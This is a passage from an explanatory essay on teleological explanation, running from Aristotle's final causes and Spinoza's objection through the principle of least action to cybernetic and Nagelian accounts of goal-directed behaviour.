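# Teleological causation and the naturalistic explanation of goal-directed behaviour

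## What a final cause is, and why early modern philosophers rejected it

Teleology is the study of ends and purposes, and a teleological explanation accounts for something by the end or goal it serves. Aristotle based much of his science of nature on such explanations in the fourth century BC, and they remained central to European science until the seventeenth century. People still use them every day to explain their own actions, animals and the organs of the body. Philosophers disagree about whether they can be literally true in the world that natural science describes, and about what would make them true.

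When someone lets go of a rock, it falls, and an Aristotelian would add that it seeks the centre of the Earth. An acorn grows by stages into an oak, which is the end of its growth. A rabbit runs from a fox in order to stay alive. We can also describe a mechanism in each case. For the rabbit, light from the fox reaches its eyes, nerves fire and muscles contract. Someone who also knows the rabbit's end can predict more than they could from this one sequence. For example, the rabbit will swerve if the fox swerves, make for another burrow if a fallen branch blocks the nearest, and stop once the fox has gone. These movements have different muscular causes, but we can describe them all as serving the same end. Knowing the acorn's end helps in a similar way, since a root that strikes a stone grows round it. An end seems to add nothing in the case of the rock, because a physicist can already work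 out its whole path from the forces and its starting position.

A *final cause* is the end for the sake of which something exists or happens, considered as one of its causes. An *efficient cause* is what brings an event about, which is nearly always what "cause" means in modern English. Calling an end a cause sounds less odd if causes include whatever belongs in the answer to a "why" question. A system or a piece of behaviour is *goal-directed* if it tends towards some outcome as its end, or goal. A *function* is what a part or trait is for. The heart's function is to pump blood, whereas noses merely happen to be useful for holding up spectacles.

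*Naturalism* is the view that everything belongs to one natural order that science can study. *Physicalism* is the stronger view that everything is physical, or that physical facts wholly determine everything else. A *reductive account* of goal-directedness explains what goal-directedness is without using the notions of goal, end or purpose. A naturalist may want such an account but does not strictly need one, because ends might be part of nature even if they cannot be analysed in other terms.

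### Plato's craftsman and Aristotle's acorn

The demand for explanation by ends is older than Aristotle. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates, in prison and awaiting execution, complains about philosophers who explain everything by its materials. They would say that he sits in his cell because his bones are hard and jointed and his sinews pull on them. He replies that these bones and sinews would long ago have been in Megara or Boeotia if he had not thought it nobler to stay and take his punishment. He argues that he could not act without them, but that the cause of his staying is his choice of what is best.

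This is hard to dispute in the case of Socrates, since his anatomy would have served him equally well as a fugitive and so does not explain why he stayed. But Socrates has a mind, and Plato extends this kind of explanation to the universe by positing a mind behind it too. In his *Timaeus*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Timaeus* (2005), a divine Craftsman imposes order on chaos by copying an eternal model. He cannot change the properties of his materials, which Plato groups under the name Necessity, and these limit how good the result can be. For instance, a massive covering would protect the brain best but would also impede sensation, so the maker of the human body has to choose between protection and sensation.

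Johansen, a historian of ancient philosophy, describes the usual contrast between Plato, whose cosmology explains outcomes by someone's intentions, and Aristotle, who posits goals in nature without reference to thoughts. In the *Physics*, Aristotle starts from a difference between natural things and artefacts. An animal or a plant has a source of motion and rest within itself, while a bed, as a bed, has none. If someone planted a wooden bed and something sprouted, it would be wood rather than a bed. The end of an acorn likewise belongs to the acorn, and nobody has to have assigned it.

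Aristotle then distinguishes four ways of answering "why?". One may cite the matter, such as the bronze of a statue; the form, such as the ratio of two to one that makes an octave; the source of the change, such as the father of a child; or the end, such as health when a man walks for the sake of it. The modern idea of an efficient cause developed from the third of these. In living things, he thinks, form, source and end often coincide, because a mature human being begets a child and the child grows into one.

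Aristotle fairly presents the opposing view, that nature has no ends because nobody in it is choosing. On this view, rain falls because vapour rises, cools and has to come down. The corn grows as a result, but the rain does not fall for the sake of the corn, any more than it falls in order to rot a crop on the threshing floor. Perhaps front teeth come up sharp and molars broad by a similar necessity, and just happen to be suited to tearing and grinding food. Animals whose parts happened to suit them survived, and the rest perished, as the earlier philosopher Empedocles said his man-faced oxen did.

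Aristotle first replies that coincidences are rare, whereas teeth come up in the same way always or nearly always. Since things happen either by coincidence or for an end, he concludes that teeth come up for an end. The argument is poor because a process can be regular without happening by luck or for a purpose. Aristotle himself remarks that rain is frequent in winter, and by the same reasoning winter rain would fall for the sake of something. Biologists can now use natural selection to explain how useful teeth become the rule without anyone aiming at them.

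Aristotle's better argument compares nature with craft. Each step in building a house is for the sake of the next and finally of the house, and if houses grew, they would grow through the same steps. Swallows make nests and spiders make webs without inquiry or deliberation, and plants send their roots down to reach nourishment. Aristotle answers the objection that nobody sees a plant deliberate by saying that craft does not deliberate either. If the shipbuilder's art were in the timber, the timber would turn into ships by nature. An end therefore requires an ordered series of steps that runs to completion unless something interferes, but nothing needs to have that completion in mind. Aristotle adds that the completion must be good, so death, though it comes last in a life, is not what the life is for.

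Two further parts of Aristotle's theory bear on later disputes. First, something can have an end without reaching it. A doctor who pours out the wrong dose is still trying to heal, and Aristotle likewise treats deformed animals as failures in a purposive effort. We say that a man walked "in vain" if he walked to help his digestion and got no relief, but it would be absurd to say that he bathed in vain because no eclipse followed, since producing an eclipse was never the point of bathing. Second, explanation by ends is compatible with explanation by mechanism. A saw must have iron teeth if it is to cut, because iron is hard. Aristotle calls the need for iron "hypothetical" because it holds given the end. A complete account of the saw includes both its purpose and the properties of its material.

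### An end that comes too late

In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza wrote that the doctrine of final causes turns nature upside down, because it treats what is really a cause as an effect and puts what comes later first. Robert Pasnau (2001), in *Intentionality and Final Causes*, illustrates the charge with Spinoza's own example of a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. If the stone fell in order to kill him, then his death explains the fall. But he had not yet died when the stone left the roof, and an event that has not yet happened seems unable to cause anything.

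Spinoza accepted that people act for ends, but he held that talk of ends, when it is true, is a loose way of describing desires. He argues in *Ethics Part 4, Of Human Bondage, or the Strength of the Emotions* that when we call being lived in the final cause of a house, we mean only that a man pictured the comforts of domestic life and wanted to build one. His desire came before the house and is an ordinary efficient cause. It looks like something more because people are aware of their desires but ignorant of what causes them. In Spinoza's view, nature has no desires of this kind and so has no ends.

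The objection was four centuries old by then. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, raised it against his own view at the start of *Man's Ultimate End*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*. It says that a cause comes before its effect, but an end, as its name implies, comes last, so an end is not a cause. Aquinas answered that the end is last in execution but first in the agent's intention. A builder, for example, has the house in mind before he lays a brick.

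One can read this as conceding that the house causes nothing and only the thought of it does, which is what Spinoza would say. Pasnau argues that the medieval philosophers meant something bolder. For Avicenna, the Persian philosopher whose account became standard, the end itself exists in the agent's soul. If you cross town to meet a friend, the meeting hasn't happened yet, but it already exists in your mind, and as it exists there it moves you. William of Ockham, in the fourteenth century, objected with good reason that people take walks for the sake of actual health, which they may not have and may never get, rather than health in the mind. So he denied the premise that what does not exist causes nothing. He held that an end that does not exist can move an agent, provided that the agent loves and desires it.

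Ockham is right about what people want, but it is less clear that he has given the absent end a causal role. He also allowed that an end "moves" an agent only metaphorically, meaning that the agent loves it and acts accordingly. This love, unlike the end, already exists. John Buridan, writing within a decade or so, concluded that nothing real can depend on what does not exist. For Buridan, a house still to be built is an effect and not a cause, and the only true final causes are beings who already exist and for whose sake the work is done, such as the builder himself or God.

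These replies all require a mind, and an acorn has none. Aquinas thought it must still have an end, because an agent with no fixed tendency would have no reason to produce one effect rather than another. He compared such an agent to an arrow, which has no notion of the target but flies to it because an archer aims it. In the same way, he thought, God directs everything that lacks reason. This preserves the claim that an end comes first in someone's intention, but it makes every natural end depend on a divine plan. As Pasnau observes, the medieval model without God implies that nothing in nature except thinking agents acts for an end. Ockham recognized this, and said that by reason alone the question of what fire is for does not arise, although faith taught him otherwise.

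Even for someone who believes in God, the comparison with an archer's arrow does not fully explain how natural things are directed at goals. The target is the archer's goal, and the arrow would fly the same way if a gust of wind had launched it on that path. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, calls this kind of teleology extrinsic: God arranges mechanisms to serve his purposes, and nothing in the mechanisms is directed at anything. Aquinas does speak of a natural inclination in things, which is more than an arrow has, but the comparison does not explain what that inclination consists in, which is what someone asking about the acorn wants to know.

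### Useless, barren or absurd

The founders of modern science had several complaints about final causes. Francis Bacon thought the search for them was fruitless, and compared it to a virgin consecrated to God, who bears no children. René Descartes wrote in 1641 that the purposes of things are of no use in physics. Both objections are about method, and someone could accept them while believing that nature is full of purposes that physicists should not guess at. Thomas Hobbes went further in 1651, when he wrote that university teachers explain the sinking of heavy bodies by an "endeavour to be below", as if stones had desires or could perceive where they were going.

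Kodaj, who collects these passages, thinks the mockery is misdirected. Few people who believe that an embryo or a seed has a goal suppose that it is making plans. If they mean only that a seed resembles an agent in some respect, they still have to say which, and ridicule does not settle whether there is such a resemblance. Hobbes's joke does count against anyone whose only account of ends requires a mind. Aristotle had denied that ends require a mind, but his remark about shipbuilding and timber is an analogy and leaves much of the positive account of ends unstated.

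Final causes were easier to give up in the study of falling bodies than in the study of organisms. The English chemist Robert Boyle likened the world to the great clock at Strasbourg, whose figures move on schedule without anyone moving them. He nonetheless allowed naturalists to infer what an animal's parts are for from their structure and evident use. In *Teleology*, a collection edited by Bernáth and Kodaj (2023), the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse describes the result as an uneasy division of labour, in which science studied the contrivance and theology inferred a designer. This arrangement produced good biology, but it left religion to explain what made it true that an eye is for seeing.

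In his *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant tried to keep the practice of judging organisms by their ends without the theology. He described an organism as a self-organising being in which each part is both cause and effect of the others. Unlike a watch, a tree can grow, repair itself and produce another of its kind. Kant concluded that human beings cannot help understanding living things as if they were purposive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), he took this purposiveness to be only apparent, a product of the limits of our own faculties. In his view, judging organisms by ends does not give us knowledge that ends are at work in them.

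Kant's position works for biologists, who can go on asking what the spleen is for, but it is less satisfying as philosophy. If thinking in terms of purposes reliably leads to discoveries about organisms, we want to know what it is about organisms that explains this, and Kant's answer is more about how humans think than about organisms.

### Goals that are never reached

Spinoza's objection assumes that a final cause would have to be a later event that produces an earlier one. Philosophers call this retrocausation, and some think it is possible. Kodaj points out that this view of final causes is attractive because causes explain their effects and make them more likely. If goals are causes of this kind, they explain the behaviour that leads to them and make it more likely. Anyone who accepts backward causation could reject Spinoza's complaint about the order of events.

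The picture fails for another reason, which Kodaj credits to the philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, who raised it in 2006 before building their own model of a teleological law. A future event that never happens cannot cause anything. If goals were later events acting backwards, every goal-directed process would therefore have to reach its goal, and some plainly do not. Suppose that the fox catches the rabbit. The rabbit's survival beyond that moment never happens, so it cannot have caused the rabbit to run, yet the rabbit was running in order to survive. Kodaj's example is a foetus that dies in an accident at three months. If its development was goal-directed at all, it was so even though the birth never happened.

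Retrocausation is unnecessary even when the behaviour achieves its goal. A rabbit that escapes and one that dies may run alike until the last yard. The rabbit that dies has no future survival to cause its running, so something else must explain it. That explanation is also available for the rabbit that escapes, so appealing to its future survival adds nothing.

Kodaj considers another way to defend final causes, which is that the cause might be a merely possible event, the rabbit's survival in a nearby possible world. But then things that are not actual would have effects on things that are. We ordinarily assume this cannot happen, which is why a child afraid of a monster in the bedroom can take comfort from the fact that there is no monster there. The proposal also puts the source of the rabbit's directedness outside the actual world, although the striving was supposed to belong to the rabbit.

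The argument assumes that what never exists causes nothing and that some real goals are never reached. Aristotle insisted on the second premise when he explained what "in vain" means. Ockham denied the first, but only for ends that some agent loves, so his exception does not cover an acorn that a squirrel eats before it can grow into an oak. The argument imposes a condition on theories of final causes without refuting final causes altogether: whatever gives a piece of behaviour its goal must hold whether or not the goal comes about. A present desire would meet this condition. The way a creature's body is organised, the history of its ancestors, or a law of nature that refers to the end might also meet it.

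### What is in dispute now

In 1988, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed four reasons why his colleagues distrusted teleology. Teleological notions seemed to posit a special life-force and to require causation backwards in time, and for these reasons they seemed incompatible with mechanistic explanation. They also seemed to attribute minds to things that have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a fifth complaint from other writers, that teleological claims cannot be tested.

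Life-forces had defenders, including the biologist Hans Driesch, who wrote in 1908 of an "entelechy" that guides the organism. Biologists were right to reject this idea, but an explanation by ends does not have to include a life-force. Nor does it have to run backwards in time, as unreached goals show. Without these two assumptions, the objection that final causes conflict with mechanism largely fails. Aristotle's saw, for example, is made of iron and is also for cutting, and both facts help explain it. The worry about minds is the most serious, because for most of the subject's history the only worked-out answer to Spinoza was that someone has the end in view, and a theory that does without a mind needs something definite to replace it.

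Philosophers who try to supply it often say that they want to "naturalize" teleology. Nahas and Sachs (2023), in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, argue that the phrase covers two questions. The scientific question is whether biology needs a concept of goal-directed organisms to explain things that it now explains badly. An answer has to give biologists something they can measure and test, but it may be a rough or idealised model. The metaphysical question is what nature must be like if there are goals in it, and whether this helps to find a place in nature for minds, meanings and values. An answer to this question must be true, even if it is of no use in a laboratory.

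A candle flame keeps itself going by drawing in wax and air, so a theory that defines goals by self-maintenance may have to count the flame as having a goal. A philosopher who wants to know what a goal is has to address this case, but a researcher who finds the theory fruitful for studying the control of blood sugar can ignore it. Nahas and Sachs think that some disputes between rival theories disappear once their proponents say whether they are trying to explain what a goal is or to aid scientific research, and they doubt that one theory will do both. The doubt seems reasonable, though scientific success is still relevant to the metaphysics. If biologists found that they could not do without goals, a philosopher who denied that goals exist would have to explain why.

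There are broadly four positions on the metaphysical question. The first is to eliminate ends, as Spinoza did for everything in nature except creatures with desires, and to treat talk of an acorn's goals as a projection of our own case. The second is to reduce ends to some arrangement of ordinary causes, and Bernáth and Kodaj say that current research tends to lead to this approach. The third is to hold that ends explain without causing, so that efficient causes can do all the producing of events. The philosopher of biology Denis Walsh, as Nahas and Sachs report, maintains that mechanisms answer "how" questions and goals answer "why" questions, and that each answer is complete without the other. The fourth is to take ends as fundamental. Tugby argues in *Teleology* that functions depend on goals, that attempts to reduce goals fail, and that many cases of goal-directedness rest on the powers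 of things, meaning their dispositions to produce certain effects in certain circumstances. Ends would then be part of the natural world, as Aristotle thought, with no craftsman behind them.

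## The principle of least action: does physics explain by ends?

Physicists can predict a rock's fall without mentioning an end, but they can also get the same answer using the *principle of least action*. They take the places where a body starts and finishes, compare the paths that might join them, and pick out the real one by a property of the whole path. Since the calculation uses the finishing point, several founders of mathematical physics thought it revealed final causes in lifeless matter.

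### The path of light

In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria derived the law of reflection from the assumption that light takes the shortest reflected path between two points. Light entering water does not take the shortest path, because it bends at the surface. In 1662, Pierre de Fermat showed that the bent path is the quickest if light travels more slowly in water than in air. *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics* (Glick 2023) uses the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison with a lifeguard, who reaches a swimmer soonest by running some way along the beach first, because running is faster than swimming. Fermat derived the law of refraction from the assumption that light takes the quickest path. Under this law, the ratio of the sines of the ray's angles in the two media, measured from the perpendicular to the surface, equals the ratio of light's speeds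 in those media.

Descartes had already published the sine law in 1637, deriving it from the behaviour of tennis balls hit through thin cloth. *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics* (McDonough 2009) describes how Fermat set out to refute Descartes's result and was astonished to arrive at it himself. Descartes's followers still objected that light reflected from a concave mirror sometimes takes the longest path available, and that light travels faster in water than in air. Experiments in the mid-nineteenth century proved Fermat right about the speeds, but the objection about mirrors was sound.

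Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz avoided both objections. He proposed that light takes the "most determined" path, the one that is unique in its "ease", or length multiplied by the resistance of the medium. A unique path can be longer or shorter than all its neighbours, and Leibniz could agree with the Cartesians about the speed of light. He then offered two explanations of why a ray from A to C strikes a mirror at B. One follows the ray forward from A, moment by moment, while the other deduces B from the principle, given A and C. Leibniz thought that both explanations were available for the same event and that each was complete on its own.

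This allowed nature to have ends without requiring light to have a mind. Leibniz answered the objection that a ray cannot know where it is going by saying that it does not need to, just as a billiard ball does not need to know the laws of collision. He believed that God had chosen the laws, but a physicist could use them without considering God's intentions. He also thought that final causes helped people make discoveries, and suspected that Willebrord Snell had found the law of refraction by reasoning from them.

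### Nature's expenses

Pierre Louis Maupertuis, a French mathematician, wrongly believed that light speeds up in denser media, so he needed a quantity other than time for light to minimise. In 1744 he proposed "action", which is mass times speed times distance, added up along the path, and called it the true expense that nature economises. Two years later he extended the principle to collisions and levers and took its success as evidence of God. According to Van den Abbeel (2017), *The Tension between the Mathematical and Metaphysical Strands of Maupertuis' Principle*, Maupertuis had little patience with arguments for God from the marvels of insects, since a fly may develop wonderfully only for a bird to eat it, and he wanted evidence from laws without exceptions instead.

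Veldman (2023) argues in *Mathematizing Metaphysics* that the mathematics of action did more to refute this theory than any general hostility to final causes. If nature always uses as little action as possible, light should never take the path of greatest action, but the mathematicians d'Alembert and d'Arcy pointed out that it can do so when reflected from a concave mirror. The principle also lacked the universality claimed for it. Two weights balanced on a lever do not move, so their action is zero however they are arranged, and Maupertuis had to minimise a different quantity for levers and another for collisions.

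Leonhard Euler, Maupertuis's ally and a much better mathematician, tried to prove that the version for bodies at rest was equivalent to the one for moving bodies. One step of his proof assumed that nature intends to be sparing. The result had the wrong sign, a maximum instead of a minimum, and Euler remarked that the difference did not matter in nature. This was inconsistent with his assumption, since a sparing nature would favour the minimum. Veldman concedes that the mirror alone was not decisive, because someone could say that nature economises wherever the geometry permits. This would keep the idea of thrift but give up its universality, which was Maupertuis's main reason for believing it. Euler stopped defending the teleological reading after 1753.

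Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who made the principle of least action a general tool of mechanics, wrote in 1788 that he regarded it as a simple result of the laws of mechanics, not a metaphysical principle. In 1833 the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, in *On a general Method of expressing the Paths of Light*, imagined an eye inside a hollow mirrored sphere, away from the centre. The eye sees itself reflected at two opposite points, the nearest to it and the furthest from it, and the light reflected at the furthest point takes a longer path than it would by way of any other point on the mirror. Hamilton reasoned that nature could hardly be saving a quantity that it often "lavishly expended", so he proposed calling the principle the law of *stationary* action. A path is stationary if a slight change to it makes no difference to the action to first order, just as the ground is level both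 at the top of a hill and at the bottom of a valley.

### A ball thrown and caught

In the modern form of the principle, which is due to Hamilton, the action S is the integral over time of the kinetic energy T minus the potential energy V:

S = ∫ (T − V) dt

The difference T − V is called the Lagrangian, L. It differs from Maupertuis's action, and the paths compared all share the same starting place and time and the same finishing place and time.

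Suppose that someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. Gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, and we ignore the air. Consider the trial paths y = a·t(2 − t), where y is the height in metres and t the time in seconds. Every one of them starts and ends at height zero, and a is the height at the top. The speed at time t is 2a(1 − t), so the kinetic energy is 2a²(1 − t)², which adds up to (4/3)a² over the flight. The potential energy is 9.8a·t(2 − t), which adds up to (4/3)(9.8a). The action is therefore

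S = (4/3)(a² − 9.8a)

in joule-seconds. A ball that rose only 4 metres would have an action of about −30.9, and one that rose 6 metres would have about −30.4. The lowest value, about −32.0, is at a = 4.9. Rising higher increases the average potential energy, which lowers the action, but the ball must then move faster, which raises it. The balance falls at 4.9 metres, which is how high such a ball really goes.

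So far this compares parabolas only with one another. To compare the real path with every other path, let y(t) be the path we want and write a neighbouring path as y(t) + εη(t). Here ε is a small number and η is any smooth function that is zero at the start and finish, so that the ends stay put. For a ball of mass m under gravity g, the first-order change in the action is

ε ∫ (m y′η′ − m g η) dt

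where a prime means the rate of change with time. Integrating the first term by parts moves the prime from η to y′. This also produces a term for the two ends, which vanishes because η is zero there, and leaves

−ε ∫ (m y″ + m g) η dt

The path is stationary only if this is zero for every η. If m y″ + m g were positive even briefly, we could choose an η that was positive only during that time, and the integral would not be zero. So y″ = −g at every moment, which is Newton's law for a falling body. The same steps for any Lagrangian give the *Euler–Lagrange equation*, d/dt(∂L/∂y′) = ∂L/∂y.

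The argument also works in reverse. If y″ = −g at every moment, the integral is zero for every η and the path is stationary. The statement about the whole path and the equation for each moment therefore describe the same motion. Our trial paths have y″ = −2a, so Newton's law also gives a = 4.9. However, the whole-path method uses the ball's position at two times, while Newton's uses its position and speed at one.

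For this ball the stationary path is the one of least action, because the only remaining term in the change, ε² ∫ ½m(η′)² dt, is never negative. In other systems, the path actually taken can have neither the least nor the greatest action. For example, suppose a 1 kg weight rests on a frictionless table, attached to a spring with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre. If it stays still for four seconds, as it actually does, its action is zero. If it instead swung out 1 metre and back once in that time, following a sine curve, its action would be about −0.38. With four such swings in alternating directions in the same four seconds, its action would be about 8.9.

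### Does the ball aim at the hand?

The calculation does not explain why the ball reaches the hand, so it does not support the teleological reading that the ball takes its path in order to get there. We assumed the catch and derived a launch speed of 9.8 metres per second. If gravity were twice as strong, the same calculation with the same endpoints would require a launch at 19.6 metres per second. A ball thrown at 9.8 would come down after one second and would not adjust its motion to arrive at the assumed time.

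This is a difficulty for McDonough, who defends Leibniz partly on the ground that light responds to its surroundings as a bear seeking honey does. If we tilted the mirror, light would reach C by way of a different point and would still take the easiest path. But a lamp sends out rays in many directions, and after we tilt the mirror, a different ray reaches C while the original ray goes elsewhere. A rabbit that finds its burrow blocked runs to another, but no single ray adjusts in this way. McDonough himself denies that a billiard ball's later position teleologically explains its earlier one, because the ball would not have adjusted its behaviour to get there. The same test seems to rule out a teleological explanation of the thrown ball's path.

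The principle also does not give the ball an end that it could fail to reach. In reply to a similar worry, McDonough says that a missile that never missed would still have a target. That is fair, but we can identify such a missile's target before it arrives. If a bird snatches the ball after one second, the principle applies just as well to the shorter flight, with the bird's beak as the finishing point. Any point on the path can serve as its end. Glick concludes that if there is a goal here at all, it must be the stationary value of the action, which is a feature of the whole flight and not a later state of the ball.

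Glick adds that this goal is not good or best in any obvious sense. McDonough reasonably answers that teleology need not involve a benefit, since a heat-seeking missile explodes on impact and hardly benefits from hitting its target. But once we drop both the benefit and the particular destination, very little is left of the idea of an end. *Extremum Principles* (2025) accepts this thin conception and argues that teleological explanations are legitimate throughout science because they are a form of principle about maxima and minima. On that view, a rock and a rabbit may both have goals, and we still need to explain what distinguishes the rabbit.

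It is also misleading to think of the trial paths as options that the ball passes over. No ball moving freely under this gravity could rise 4 metres and come down after 2 seconds, because that would break Newton's law. *Classical Mechanics from Energy Conservation* (2024) objects more broadly to the claim that least action shows ours to be an optimal world, on the grounds that nobody has proved that more than one world is possible.

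### Which form does the explaining?

The moment-by-moment equation does not refer to an end. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield argues in *Between Laws and Models* (2004) that it suggests an interpretation by efficient causes that is at least as good as the teleological one. Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam went further in 1968, writing that the choice between the two forms is only a matter of convenience. Gondran and Gondran (2012), in *The Principle of Least Action as interpreted by Nature*, distinguish two kinds of action that textbooks tend to conflate. One develops from initial conditions and involves no final causes. The other uses a fixed endpoint and is a tool for an observer reconstructing the path afterwards. These arguments make the teleological reading optional but do not show that it is false, because the two forms are equivalent.

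Quantum mechanics offers a reason why the principle holds. Feynman asked whether light could "smell the nearby paths" to find the quickest. In his formulation of quantum theory, we find the probability that a system gets from one state to another by adding up a contribution from every path between them. Each contribution is proportional to e^(iS/ħ), where S is the path's action and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. We can picture it as an arrow whose direction depends on the action. Near a stationary path the action hardly changes, so the arrows line up and reinforce one another. Elsewhere they point in all directions and cancel out. For our ball, the action at a = 4 differs from that at a = 4.9 by about 1.1 joule-seconds, which turns the arrow through some 10³⁴ radians, so only paths extremely close to the real one contribute noticeably to the total.

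The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that this completely defeats the teleological interpretation. Glick disagrees, because the classical principle follows exactly only in a limit where ħ is zero, which it is not, and because a principle can be informative about reality even if it follows from a deeper one. The paths also run through an abstract space of configurations, so their "interference" is unlike that of ripples on a pond. Feynman seems to have treated the paths as devices for prediction. Terekhovich's *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) takes them more seriously and connects them with Leibniz's idea that possible things strive for existence. This view faces Kodaj's objection that merely possible things do not affect actual ones.

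Glick is right that the sum over paths does not supply an ordinary causal mechanism, but it still weakens the argument that physics explains by ends. Physicists can calculate the contributions for any endpoint in the same way, so no endpoint has a special status. The stationary path stands out because of how the contributions add up.

Glick himself thinks the principle may explain as a *constraint*, an idea he takes from the philosopher Marc Lange. The conservation of energy, for example, explains why no arrangement of weights and magnets will drive a machine forever, without our having to trace the forces in each machine. Lange's test for a constraint is whether we would expect it to hold even if the particular laws of motion were different. The principle of stationary action survived the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's, and Max Planck ranked it highest among physical laws for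 that reason. If it is a constraint, it explains why laws for very different forces share a common form, which Newton's equation for one falling ball cannot explain.

The principle may have survived partly because it is so adaptable, which makes it unclear how much its resilience proves. Physicists choose the Lagrangian to suit the theory, and in relativity it is no longer simply kinetic minus potential energy. Lange says that people have more often interpreted the principle as a coincidence than as a constraint. But even a constraint would limit what the ball can do without giving it a goal. A teleological law in the fuller sense would have to specify a particular end and apply even to things that never reach it. Hawthorne and Nolan devised a law in 2006 that does both and resembles action principles in form.

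## Goal-directed behaviour as feedback and persistence, since 1943

By the 1940s, engineers were building machines that could correct their own course. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the difference between the actual state of things and an intended one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) applied this idea to animals as well as machines. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in both.

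### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as aiming at some final condition, such as contact with a target. They regard a torpedo that homes in on a ship as purposeful in itself. A clock does not count, although it was designed for a purpose, because its movement does not tend towards any final condition. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that works by *negative feedback*, in which the difference between a system's present state and its goal controls what the system does next, in a way that reduces the difference. A snake strikes too fast to correct its aim on the way, so they count the strike as purposeful but not teleological.

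Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and the room cools to 19. A strip made of two metals bends as it cools and closes a switch, which turns on the boiler. The room warms until the strip straightens and opens the switch again. The boiler's heat output is therefore also an input to the device that controls the boiler.

A homing torpedo corrects its direction in a similar way. If it points 10 degrees to the left of the ship, the sound of the ship's engines is louder at one microphone than at another, and this difference turns the rudder to the right. If each correction removes four-fifths of the error, the torpedo will be 2 degrees off after one correction and 0.4 degrees off after two. If the ship then turns, the error grows and the same process reduces it again. The future collision has no effect on the steering, because the torpedo responds only to sound that has already left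 the ship.

Corrections can also be too strong. If each one were 2.2 times the error, the torpedo would swing from 10 degrees left to 12 degrees right, then to 14.4 degrees left, and eventually miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that fails in this way, and compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. The comparison helps their case because the same theory explains both how purposeful movement works and how it fails.

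Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow blamed teleology's bad reputation mainly on its association with backward causation. Once that association was dropped, they saw no conflict between teleology and determinism, the view that earlier conditions and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, can be fully deterministic.

### Nagel's analysis

Several philosophers and biologists of the 1940s and 1950s, including Richard Braithwaite and Gerd Sommerhoff, defined goal-directed behaviour by its pattern rather than by a mechanism such as feedback. Behaviour has *plasticity* if it can reach the same outcome from many starting points or by different causal routes. Braithwaite counted different surroundings, as well as different positions, as different starting points. Behaviour has *persistence* if it corrects course towards the outcome after a disturbance or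 obstacle. Kodaj illustrates both with a rat in a maze that has food at the centre. The rat's behaviour is plastic because it finds the food from any entrance, and persistent because it takes another route if someone blocks a passage. An experimenter can test for both without knowing anything about the rat's brain.

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the best-known version of the idea in 1961, and Tugby sets it out in detail. Suppose that a system S, with parts A, B and C whose states can vary, is in some overall state G. A *primary variation* is a change in one of the parts that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. S is goal-directed towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change so that S remains in G or heads back to it. We can add a variable, E, for the surroundings to cover systems that also compensate for changes outside them.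 Nagel also required G to be distinctive of the system, and the states of the parts to be independent of one another in a sense discussed below.

For body temperature, S is a person and G is an internal temperature of about 37 degrees. A is the heat the muscles produce, B is the blood flow through the skin and C is the sweating rate. A resting adult produces roughly 100 watts of heat and loses the same amount. If she starts cycling hard, her muscles might produce 500 watts. This is a primary variation, because if B and C stayed the same, the extra 400 watts would warm a 70 kg body by about one degree every ten minutes. But the blood vessels in her skin widen and she sweats, and evaporating about 0.6 litres of sweat an hour is enough to remove the extra heat. If she moves to a cold room instead, the change is in E, and her body compensates by narrowing these vessels and shivering.

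The account is reductive because it does not use the notion of purpose. G is only a label for a state, here a thermometer reading, and the rest of the account describes which changes follow which. Nagel concluded that biologists could in principle restate all their claims about goals in these terms. He thought they prefer teleological language when they want to emphasise the outcome of a process, and mechanical language when they want to emphasise the conditions that start it.

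The account also makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. A person's body can stay at 37 degrees in a cool bedroom or a hot kitchen, but not for long in a freezing sea. A system that compensates for a wider range of primary variations is more goal-directed, and any minimum range would be arbitrary. Nagel and Braithwaite both accepted this.

### Marbles and pendulums

Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, an early criticism of the 1943 paper, used a pendulum as one of its examples. If a gust of wind pushes a hanging pendulum, it makes smaller and smaller swings until it settles at its lowest point. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl also ends up at the bottom. Both seem plastic and persistent, but few people would say that a marble has a goal.

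Nagel excluded systems such as pendulums by requiring the parts of a goal-directed system to be independent. A steam engine's governor has two weighted arms that spin faster and rise as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms, so the connection between them exists only because someone made it. A pendulum has no comparable parts. When a bob of mass m hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, the force that pulls it back along its path is mg sin θ, so the displacement fixes the force. The body's temperature control passes Nagel's test, because a drug that prevents sweating can leave a person hot and dry.

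This condition captures a real difference, but whether a system meets it depends on what we are allowed to disconnect. We can also take the pendulum into orbit, where a displaced bob would not be pulled back towards its old position. Nagel would have to explain why removing the governor's linkage shows that its variables are independent while making the pendulum weightless does not.

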